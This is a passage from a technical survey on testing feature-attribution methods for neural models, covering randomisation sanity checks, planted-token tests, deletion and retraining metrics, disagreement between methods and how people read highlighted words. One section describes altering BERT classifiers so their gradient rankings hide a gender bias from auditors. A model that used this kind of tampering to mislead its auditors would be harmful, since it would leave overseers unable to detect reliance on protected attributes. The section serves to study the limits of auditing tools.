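The weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The label test shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised them. In the experiment, this network got over 95% of its training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. The test then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the training diagnoses are random, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

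Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test: their maps barely changed however much of the network was randomized. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produced images much like those from the two guided methods.

The verdict depends partly on how one compares the maps. On a standard measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for one large network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave a split result, which a picture of four pixels can illustrate:

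| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gradient, scrambled network | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input, scrambled | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

A heatmap that shows only the size of each score ranks the pixels identically before and after scrambling, because the dark pixels always score zero. With signs included, the order of the two bright pixels reverses. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when they ignored signs, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. A viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the maps, and might mistake a largely random network's map for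 a real explanation.

#### Does a failure condemn the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. If an image shows only a handwritten digit on an empty background, a correct map should highlight the digit. An untrained network may also respond most strongly there, in which case its map would match the trained network's even if the method depends on the model.

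Another test used tasks on which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, a network had to detect whether half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods passed.

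This evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. On the original tasks, a developer still couldn't use the map to tell a trained network from a random one, so it makes sense to run the test on the task at hand. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

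#### Scrambling a text model

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the tests on a BERT classifier of short film reviews. When they scrambled even its top layer, the scores from integrated gradients typically had about zero similarity to the originals. On images, the same method had still shown the object's outline after scrambling.

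They attribute the difference to the last step of the calculation. A text score adds up hundreds of products, one for each number in the embedding, and their positive and negative values largely cancel, leaving little trace of the input in the score. Embeddings also have no visible outline to preserve.

So integrated gradients passes the test on text, but the BERT results for planted tokens showed that with the wrong baseline it can miss the deciding token most of the time. Passing the test shows that the scores depend on the model, but not that they pick out the right tokens.

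### Planting the answer

On a real task, nobody knows which tokens the model relied on. Bastings and colleagues get around this by training a model whose evidence they control:

1. Invent a rule that links special tokens to labels.
2. Insert the tokens into copies of real examples, set the labels by the rule and add the copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on this mixture and another on the original data.
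4. Test both models on new examples that all follow the rule.
5. Rank the tokens in those examples with each method and check how close to the top the special tokens come.

The fourth step makes the test trustworthy. BERT models trained on the mixture got at least 99.7% of the new examples right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The special tokens were therefore enough to predict the label, and the rest of the text didn't help. Adding the planted examples to the training data lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset.

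The rules came in three types:

| Rule | How it sets the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" count only if another special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | Both appear, and whichever comes first gives the label |

The two-token rules resemble real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself. For these rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that its presence alone didn't mark an example as artificial.

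#### Two ways to mark the ranking

Precision@k is the share of the shortcut's k tokens that appear in the top k places. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find them all. Suppose a method ranks the tokens of two reviews, both with the ordered pair:

first review: #1, film, dull, #0

second review: #0, #1, plot, dull

The top two places contain one of the special tokens in the first review and both in the second, so precision@2 is 3/4, or 75%. To find both tokens, one has to read four places down in the first review and two in the second, so the mean rank is 3.

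The table gives precision on long film reviews. LIME used 3,000 masked copies of each review, and integrated gradients used a mask token as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (L2 norm) | 99% | 87% | 96% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
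| Gradient × input | 59% | 35% | 50% | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 62% | 61% | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| LIME | 99% | 77% | 71% | 100% | 66% | 80% |

For BERT, the simplest method, gradient length, was clearly the best. It scored at least 99% in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and the 87% here was its lowest. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its result to the vector already there, but they didn't test this explanation.

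All four methods were perfect on the LSTM's single-token rule, so that test didn't show how they differ. Gradient × input fell to 35% when the rule also depended on a second token.

On BERT's token-in-context rule, LIME had a precision of 77% but a mean rank of 97, in reviews of about 200 tokens. It often ranked one special token near the top and the other far lower. A developer reading the top ten tokens would probably have seen only half of the rule. Gradient length had a mean rank of 2, the best possible.

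Settings mattered nearly as much as the choice of method. LIME's precision on single tokens in Wikipedia comments dropped from 98% to 67% when it used 100 masked copies instead of 1,000. An earlier study found planted tokens in short film reviews only 12–13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues attribute the low rate to the study's averaging of the numbers in each gradient.

These results come only from classifiers, with one training run per model. The planted tokens also decide the label by themselves, while in most reviews the evidence is spread over many ordinary words. A method that can't find a planted token is a poor choice for finding shortcuts, but a method that finds it may still do badly when the evidence is spread out.

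### Deleting the top tokens

Deletion tests work on the real model and the real text. The usual pair comes from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the formulas, where p is the probability of the class being explained:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top tokens)

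sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top tokens alone)

The model gave the film review a 97% probability of "negative". Suppose the probability is 40% without "3 out of 10" and 95% with only those words. A ranking that puts the rating first then has a comprehensiveness of 0.57 and a sufficiency of 0.02. A high comprehensiveness is good, but so is a low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how far the probability falls when the model sees only the top tokens.

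The two tests can disagree about a ranking that may well be right. In the earlier review with two damning words, removing the top-ranked word doesn't change the score, so comprehensiveness is zero, but keeping only that word preserves the full score, so sufficiency is perfect.

The results also depend on how many tokens one removes. ERASER therefore repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use a version that also allows for how the model behaves on a blank input:

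S = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(top tokens alone))

normalised sufficiency = (S − S0) / (1 − S0)

S0 is the value of S when the input is blank. If a blank input gives "negative" a probability of 50%, then S0 is 0.53 in the film review. S is 0.98, so the normalised score is 0.45 / 0.47, or 0.96. The three words therefore recover 96% of the increase in probability that the full review produces over a blank input. A high sufficiency is good in this version, so readers need to know which formula a paper uses to interpret its tables.

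#### What a deletion score can hide

Deletion tests favour methods that score tokens by deletion. Huang and Chan point out that value zeroing, which blanks a token's information inside the model, should in theory do best on any test that measures how far the probability falls. Their deletion test instead counted how often the predicted answer changed, which may weaken this advantage. Value zeroing still did best on Llama when they removed the highest-ranked tokens, though attention did best on Mistral.

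A second problem is that a model may react to how unusual the altered text is. Madsen and colleagues therefore call scores faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. By their account, gradient methods fail the first condition and removal methods fail the second. The definition suits their own model, which was trained on masked text, but few language models meet the second condition.

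Rankings are also harder to test on generated text, because a model can often answer from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed top-ranked sentences from prompts for short biographies and checked whether the new output still implied the original statement. Removal had a limited effect with every scoring method, since the models could write plausible biographies without the evidence. A small effect may therefore mean the model didn't need the prompt, rather than that the ranking was wrong.

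Some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, methods with the completeness property pass this test automatically. A method that gave the whole total to the first token of every text would also pass, so the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

### Retraining after deletion

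Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), removes the top-ranked parts from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, the altered test inputs resemble its training data. If its accuracy is low, the removed parts carried information that the rest didn't. Keep-and-retrain (KAR) instead keeps only the top-ranked parts.

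Mundhenk and colleagues used this pair of tests to evaluate SMOE Scale, and plain gradients did almost equally well whether the top-ranked pixels were kept or removed. Plain gradients also pass the weight-scrambling test, so their maps depend on the network, but they show little about which pixels carry the information.

Retraining has its own weakness because it tests a new model. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and a method correctly ranks them first. A new classifier trained without the ratings can learn from words like "unwatchable" and do nearly as well, so ROAR would give the correct ranking a low score.

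Andreas Madsen, Nicholas Meade and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a recursive version for text. They removed some top-ranked tokens, retrained the model, ranked the remaining tokens with the new model and repeated the process. Once the ratings are gone, "unwatchable" should rise to the top and be removed next. They tested LSTMs and concluded that a method's performance depends on the task.

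The keep variant can make the opposite error and give an unfaithful ranking a high score. For example, a method might keep only a comma when the model predicts "negative" and only a full stop when it predicts "positive". A new classifier could learn this code and score almost perfectly, even though the punctuation had no influence on the original model. Comparing the method with a random ranking wouldn't reveal the problem, because a random ranking doesn't encode the model's prediction.

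Both tests are too expensive to run on most large language models. Comparing six methods at five levels of deletion, once with the top-ranked parts removed and once with them kept, takes 60 training runs.

### Soft deletion

Ordinary, or "hard", deletion uses only the order of the tokens. If the top 20% are deleted, a token in that group with a score of 0.9 is treated the same as one with 0.5. Zhao and Aletras proposed "soft" tests, which use the scores as probabilities. In the keep test, a token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying, and otherwise zeros replace some or all of its embedding. In the removal test, it has a 10% chance of staying. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that soft tests have proved more robust than hard ones.

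For models that write text, the test compares the next-token probabilities before and after the change. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With D0 for the distance when every embedding is zero:

Soft-NS = max(0, D0 − distance in the keep test) / D0

Soft-NC = distance in the removal test / D0

If the distance is 0.5 when everything is blanked, 0.2 in the keep test and 0.4 in the removal test, then Soft-NS is 0.6 and Soft-NC is 0.8. Higher is better for both.

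#### Why random scores came second

Huang and Chan found a serious bias in these measures. Because the scores set the chance of keeping each token, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, and a model that sees more of the text naturally behaves more as it did before. Here are the keep-test results for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
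|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose. Results based on the uncorrected measures therefore need rereading. *Noiser* (2025), for example, adds Soft-NS and Soft-NC to get its faithfulness score. The 2024 comparison of multilingual and monolingual models divides each result by that of a random baseline, so anything above 1 beats chance. This is useful, but it removes the bias only if the random scores have the same average as the method's.

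The correction raises every score to a power α, which Huang and Chan choose so that the average equals a target, π. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45, while a rival's scores average 0.6. With α = 0.5:

0.81^0.5 = 0.9 and 0.09^0.5 = 0.3

average = (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6

Both methods now keep 60% of the tokens on average, so neither benefits from showing the model more text. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

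The correction can't change a score of exactly zero, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If a method gives 60% of the tokens a score of zero, no power can bring its average score above 0.4. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that blanked embeddings remain unlike anything in ordinary text.

#### The corrected benchmark

They tested nine sets of scores on two sentiment tasks, one set of yes-or-no questions and two writing tasks. The averages were:

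| Method | Llama, keep | Llama, remove | Mistral, keep | Mistral, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
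| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Every method beat random scores in the keep test, most by similar amounts. In the removal test, the methods hardly differed from random scores. Attention, value zeroing and ReAGent did worse than random scores on Llama, and plain gradients and gradient × input did worse on Mistral. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, DeepLIFT, gradient × input and integrated gradients also did worse than random scores.

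Grad-ELLM's lead on the smaller Llama comes entirely from the yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398 and randomly assigned scores got 1.888. Values above 1 mean that removing part of the text changed the output more than blanking all of it. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550, behind value zeroing at 0.568 and attention at 0.567. Its lead also depends on letting the model redistribute its attention after each deletion. When Huang and Chan held the attention weights at their original values, Grad-ELLM dropped to seventh of nine on Llama, though it stayed first on Mistral.

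The averages don't show that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the input remained. In the keep test with Llama on short film reviews, most methods had their advantage when 50% to 65% of the text remained. But people usually look at the top 10% or 20% of tokens, where the benchmark gives little evidence that the rankings beat chance. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the rankings are wrong at the top or whether a model needs more context before any ranking can help it.

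### Other comparisons on language models

*ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It removed or kept the top 20% of tokens and used random permutations to judge whether each result could be due to chance. The main finding was that faithfulness depends on how the tokens are removed. The same ranking, for the same model and text, can pass with one kind of deletion and fail with another.

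Jantsch and colleagues blanked tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's input and found that plain gradients did no better than random rankings, either on reading comprehension or on long film reviews, where plain gradients scored 0.06 and random rankings 1.49. Huang and Chan tested the same model on the same kind of reviews and also found plain gradients close to chance. Gradient length had reached 99% precision on BERT, but both the model and the evidence were different. In a real review, the evidence is usually spread through the whole text.

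Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, rank tokens by looking for recurring patterns in how a model's internal vectors change from one token to the next. Their main test compares these rankings with ones generated by GPT-4.1, which they checked against human rankings. This measures plausibility, because GPT-4.1's rankings were based on which words ought to matter, without access to the tested model's calculations.

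Joshi and colleagues also masked the top tokens, and the two tests gave conflicting results. On negative product reviews with a Mistral model, DMDINTEL recovered 68% of the words on GPT-4.1's list, compared with 62% for integrated gradients. But masking its top tokens cut accuracy by only 17.76%, compared with 26.75% for integrated gradients. They describe their method as consistently first or second in the masking test, but by their figures for the drop in accuracy, it came last of three methods in four of nine cases.

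Shilpika and colleagues tested rankings for generated text by replacing each prompt token with likely alternatives and counting how often the model still gave exactly the same response. Replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores tended to produce more varied responses, as it should if the scores are faithful. However, the scores themselves come from averaging over replacements, so the test is closer to a consistency check than to independent evidence. It also covers only seven prompts and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

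Most of these comparisons introduce a new method and find that it does well:

| Comparison | Test | Method that did best | Proposed by the same researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan | Corrected soft deletion | Grad-ELLM for removing, no clear winner for keeping | Grad-ELLM |
| Jantsch and colleagues | Zeroing embeddings | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Layer-wise Target Propagation |
| Joshi and colleagues | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | DMDINTEL in most cases | DMDINTEL |
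| Bastings and colleagues | Planted shortcuts | Gradient length for BERT, no single winner for LSTM | None |

Researchers know their own method best and can tune it most carefully, though this doesn't make their results wrong. Huang and Chan tuned Grad-ELLM's layers on the test itself, while most of the methods they compared it with ran on default settings. The planted-shortcut study didn't promote a method of its own, and it found that one of the oldest and simplest methods worked best for BERT.

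### A minimal testing routine

A developer who wants to rely on token rankings for one model and one task can run a small version of these tests in the following order:

1. **Set some examples aside.** Choose the target, layers, baseline and number of steps on one group of texts, and report results on another.
2. **Scramble a copy of the model.** Randomise its top layer, then all its layers, and compare the signed scores with the originals on a few dozen texts. If the ranking barely changes, stop and try another method.
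3. **Plant a cue.** Train a copy of the model on a two-token rule, confirm that it follows the rule and check both precision and mean rank. If training is too expensive, put a made-up fact in the prompt, ask a question that depends on it and confirm that changing the fact changes the answer. The fact should then rank near the top.
4. **Delete and keep the top tokens.** Use the share of tokens that people will actually look at, plus a smaller and a larger share. Compare the result with random sets of the same number of tokens, and blank the tokens in at least two ways.
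5. **Look at the failures.** Read the texts on which the ranking did no better than a random one, and check whether they have something in common, such as length or repeated evidence.

Apart from any training in the third step, the fourth step takes most of the compute. With 100 texts, three shares, both keeping and removing, two ways of blanking, and six sets of tokens (the ranked set and five random ones), it takes 100 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 7,200 forward passes. A classifier can run these in minutes, but a large language model with long prompts may be slow enough to require using fewer texts.

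A method that finds the planted cue but does no better than random deletion on real text may still be useful for finding simple shortcuts, but it shouldn't be used to explain ordinary predictions. If the result depends on the blanking method, the developer should report both figures, because the test doesn't show which is right.

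## Why a ranking can mislead its reader

A ranking can mislead people even if the method behind it did well in these tests. Another method with a similar test score may contradict it, or the reader may draw a conclusion about the model that the ranking can't support. A developer can also alter a model to make its rankings look harmless, and people misread highlights even when the highlights accurately reflect the model.

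### When methods disagree

In the film review that mentions "eastwood", four methods ranked that word anywhere from first to last. Bastings and colleagues imagine a developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a label. After seeing the four maps, this developer would be unsure whether the review supported or weakened the suspicion.

Explanation methods often conflict on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all ignored differences in the scores, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. One recalled a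 loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news by topic, using the top 11 words in texts that averaged about 44 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 places held the same word. This figure overstates the disagreement, because a word counts only if both methods put it in the same place. The rankings "dull, plot, film, slow" and "plot, film, slow, dull" contain the same words, but no place matches. When order didn't count, plain gradients and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words, while two random lists would share about 25%.

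Disagreement between methods seems to grow with the number of parts to rank. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into a few regions. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 on single pixels.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Each pair explained why a model rated a defendant as likely to reoffend. People justified about a third of their answers by a method's theory or how recently it was published, and about another third by which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Choosing by intuition favours the most plausible ranking,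 which is especially risky in debugging.

Some of the conflict is harmless, because methods that measure different things should rank inputs differently. The results on the reoffending data fit this explanation well. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second estimates contribution, and these two quantities gave opposite rankings even in the two-input investment model.

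Methods can also disagree when they estimate the same thing. Gradient × input and integrated gradients both estimate contribution, but one gave "eastwood" the lowest score and the other a middling one. The choice of baseline may explain the difference, but a developer would still need to know which baseline was right. Bastings and colleagues also point out that most methods are described as finding the features most relevant to a prediction, which doesn't tell users what the scores measure. It is safer to start with a specific question. To find out whether a name affects the label, for example, the developer can replace "eastwood" with other names and see whether the prediction changes.

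*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. That would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also produces a different model, so it can't resolve a disagreement about a model already in use.

### Questions the scores can't answer

Someone who has settled on one method may still ask too much of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that, for some ordinary questions about a model, a whole family of methods can do no better than guessing. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Its members have two properties:

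- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if there are several baselines.
- **Linearity:** if a model just adds up a separate function of each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

The questions are about what happens when one input changes slightly from its real value. For example, would a higher credit score improve this applicant's chance of a loan? Would altering the watermark on this X-ray change the diagnosis?

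A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the real input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 1 at x = 1. Completeness fixes the scores:

score in A = f(1) − f(0) = 1 − 0 = 1

score in B = f(1) − f(0) = 1 − 0 = 1

A and B have the same score, but raising x slightly from its real value would raise A's output and, if B's downward slope continues, lower B's. A third model could match A everywhere near 1 but output −5 at the baseline. Its score would be 6, even though it responds to small changes in x exactly as A does.

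Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can always happen. For any behaviour near the real input and any score, some model has both. Suppose an analyst uses a rule such as "if the score is above 0.5, the model is sensitive to this input". The theorem is about the rule's guaranteed performance across all the models that the analyst might be looking at:

guaranteed rate of correct alarms ≤ worst rate of false alarms

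Tossing a coin achieves equality, since it raises the alarm half the time in either case.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, as an all-zero input usually does. The second is that the model comes from a class that includes functions that vary freely outside that range, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

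A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the input, though people often infer both. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second inference, concluding from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

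#### What escapes the theorem

This problem doesn't arise with linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere and most methods recover it. The plain gradient also correctly gives the effect of extremely small changes. In the example, the gradient at x = 1 is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. By completeness, the scores also add up to the total change in output between the baseline and the real input.

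For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a 10-pixel watermark, assuming that the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models whose output shifts by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. That number is for the worst case, and a few well-chosen edits may be enough for a particular model.

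The theorem is also about the worst case, and training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks. They trained ten for each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used each method's scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests were on single pixels, however, which people rarely interpret one at a time.

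None of the experiments used text, where integrated gradients with a suitable baseline has found planted tokens almost every time. The method can therefore give useful information about some models. But someone who wants to know what a particular edit would do should make the edit and see how the output changes.

#### Correlated evidence

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for models retrained on the same data, no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every feature against every other, not that their scores add up to a total. The program Lean has checked the proof.

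Suppose low ratings and the word "unwatchable" nearly always occur together. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying mainly on the rating and the other mainly on the word. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each classifier, so it isn't stable across training runs. A stable ranking would have to misdescribe one of the classifiers or leave the two features unordered. A developer who retrains a model should therefore compute the rankings again.

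### Rankings that a developer can fake

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) considered a developer who wants to hide how a model works. They altered BERT classifiers by adding a component that hardly affected the predictions but dominated the gradients. The altered models gave the same prediction as the originals 99% of the time on film reviews and 98% of the time when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

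The rankings changed completely. The table shows how often each method ranked the first word of a film review highest. The gradient scores here are the absolute value of gradient × input.

| Method | Original model | Altered model | Altered model, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

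Integrated gradients was affected least, because it depends on how the output changes along a whole path, and the alteration barely changed the output. The stronger version of the alteration still made its rankings misleading for nearly half the reviews, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 92.4%.

Wang and colleagues then tried to hide a real bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with very few female surgeons or male physicians, so that the model would learn to rely on gender. In the original model, pronouns such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15.2% above the average token's. After the researchers altered the model to hide the bias, the pronouns scored 55.9% below average. An auditor relying on the gradients would have concluded that gender hardly mattered, though integrated gradients still put the pronouns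 53.9% above average.

An auditor therefore can't use a gradient ranking to clear a model whose developer has something to hide. Wang and colleagues expect the alteration to be hard to find by inspecting the model's weights. Further training might remove it, but that would also change the model, so the auditor wouldn't know whether a new ranking reflected the old model's reasoning or the new one's.

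Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different from one another as possible. Methods that only use the model's outputs, such as LIME and SHAP, aren't affected by misleading gradients, but other researchers have fooled those methods too. Wang and colleagues left open whether a single model could fool every kind of method at once. Disagreement between methods is only weak evidence of tampering, since they often disagree about models that no one has tampered with.

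In a case like this, the altered model still makes the original's predictions, so an auditor can test for the bias more simply and directly by swapping "he" and "she" in the biographies and counting how many predictions change. Deletion tests would also help, provided that the auditor runs them on the model under investigation, because a good result for the same method on another model doesn't show that its rankings are reliable on this one. If removing the top-ranked word almost never changes the output, something is wrong with the ranking.

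### Confident answers to nonsense

A ranking can also look wrong because the model behaves strangely. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked word and ranked the remaining words again, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One would expect the surviving words to be the ones that matter.

In one example, a model had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a passage on Nikola Tesla. The process reduced the question to "did", but the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A search for the shortest possible versions cut questions about passages to an average of 2.27 words and questions about pictures to 2.30.

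Feng and colleagues found that people couldn't make sense of the reduced questions. Their score on questions about passages fell from 80.58 to 31.72, although the reduction was designed to keep the model's answers the same. When shown a reduced question next to one shortened at random, people preferred the reduced one only 53.70% of the time.

These results expose a weakness in the sufficiency test, in which a ranking scores well if its top tokens alone preserve the prediction. A perfect score is zero, meaning no drop in probability. For the Tesla question, the drop is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, so the probability actually rises. A ranking headed by "did" would therefore pass easily, even though a reader could learn nothing sensible from it about how the model answers questions.

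Feng and colleagues mostly blame the model. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage described two teams. The ranking placed "Broncos" last, as the least influential word. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with confidence still at about 0.9. The low rank was accurate because the model didn't need the word to produce its answer. Training had never taught the model to be unsure about a question missing a necessary word.

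Further training can help with this. After Feng and colleagues trained the model to be uncertain about reduced questions, the shortest versions that preserved its answers grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on average, and its accuracy on normal questions rose slightly, from 77.41% to 78.03%. These models are old, so the figures are little guide to how current ones would behave.

The experiment also showed that a ranking can be fragile. In a question about a company that won free advertising, removing the lowest-ranked word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least. A ranking describes the model's behaviour on one exact text and may not hold for a version that differs by one unimportant word.

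### How people read highlighted words

Even if the ranking is faithful and the model is sound, the reader still has to interpret the shading correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded in some strength of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so any relation to a word's length or meaning was due to chance.

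If people simply read the colours, nothing else should affect their ratings. Colour did have by far the largest effect, but several other things mattered too:

- **Word length:** ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell.
- **Sentence length:** words in short sentences got higher ratings.
- **Meaning:** strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shading justified.
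- **Practice:** ratings drifted upwards over the session.

The effect of meaning is the most worrying for anyone debugging a model. The workers seem to have mixed their own view of which tokens should matter with how much each token influenced the model. One of them saw a full stop shaded in red, wondered why it would be important and gave it a 3. If a model relied on punctuation as a shortcut, a reader could see this clearly in the shading and still not believe it.

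Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with a fact-checking task, and again in English with scores from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German study, so the evidence for a position effect is weak.

#### Neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, studied how the shading of one word affects the reading of the next. They asked 100 people about sentences from Wikipedia. In a sentence containing "New York", for example, the question is whether a pale "York" seems more important beside a dark "New" than it would alone.

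Neighbouring words clearly affect how important a shaded word looks, though the exact pattern is uncertain. With random shading, a word on the left that belonged to the same phrase pulled the rating of the next word towards its own. Unrelated neighbours did the opposite, so a pale word looked even less important beside a dark one. With real SHAP scores, both effects appeared again, but came from the word on the right. The study also confirmed the effect of word length and found no significant effect of position.

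Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words, since people read "New York" as one unit. They describe their study as proof that the problem exists in one common setting, where untrained readers see English text with coloured words. Specialists who look at saliency maps every day may read them differently.

#### Bars instead of colours

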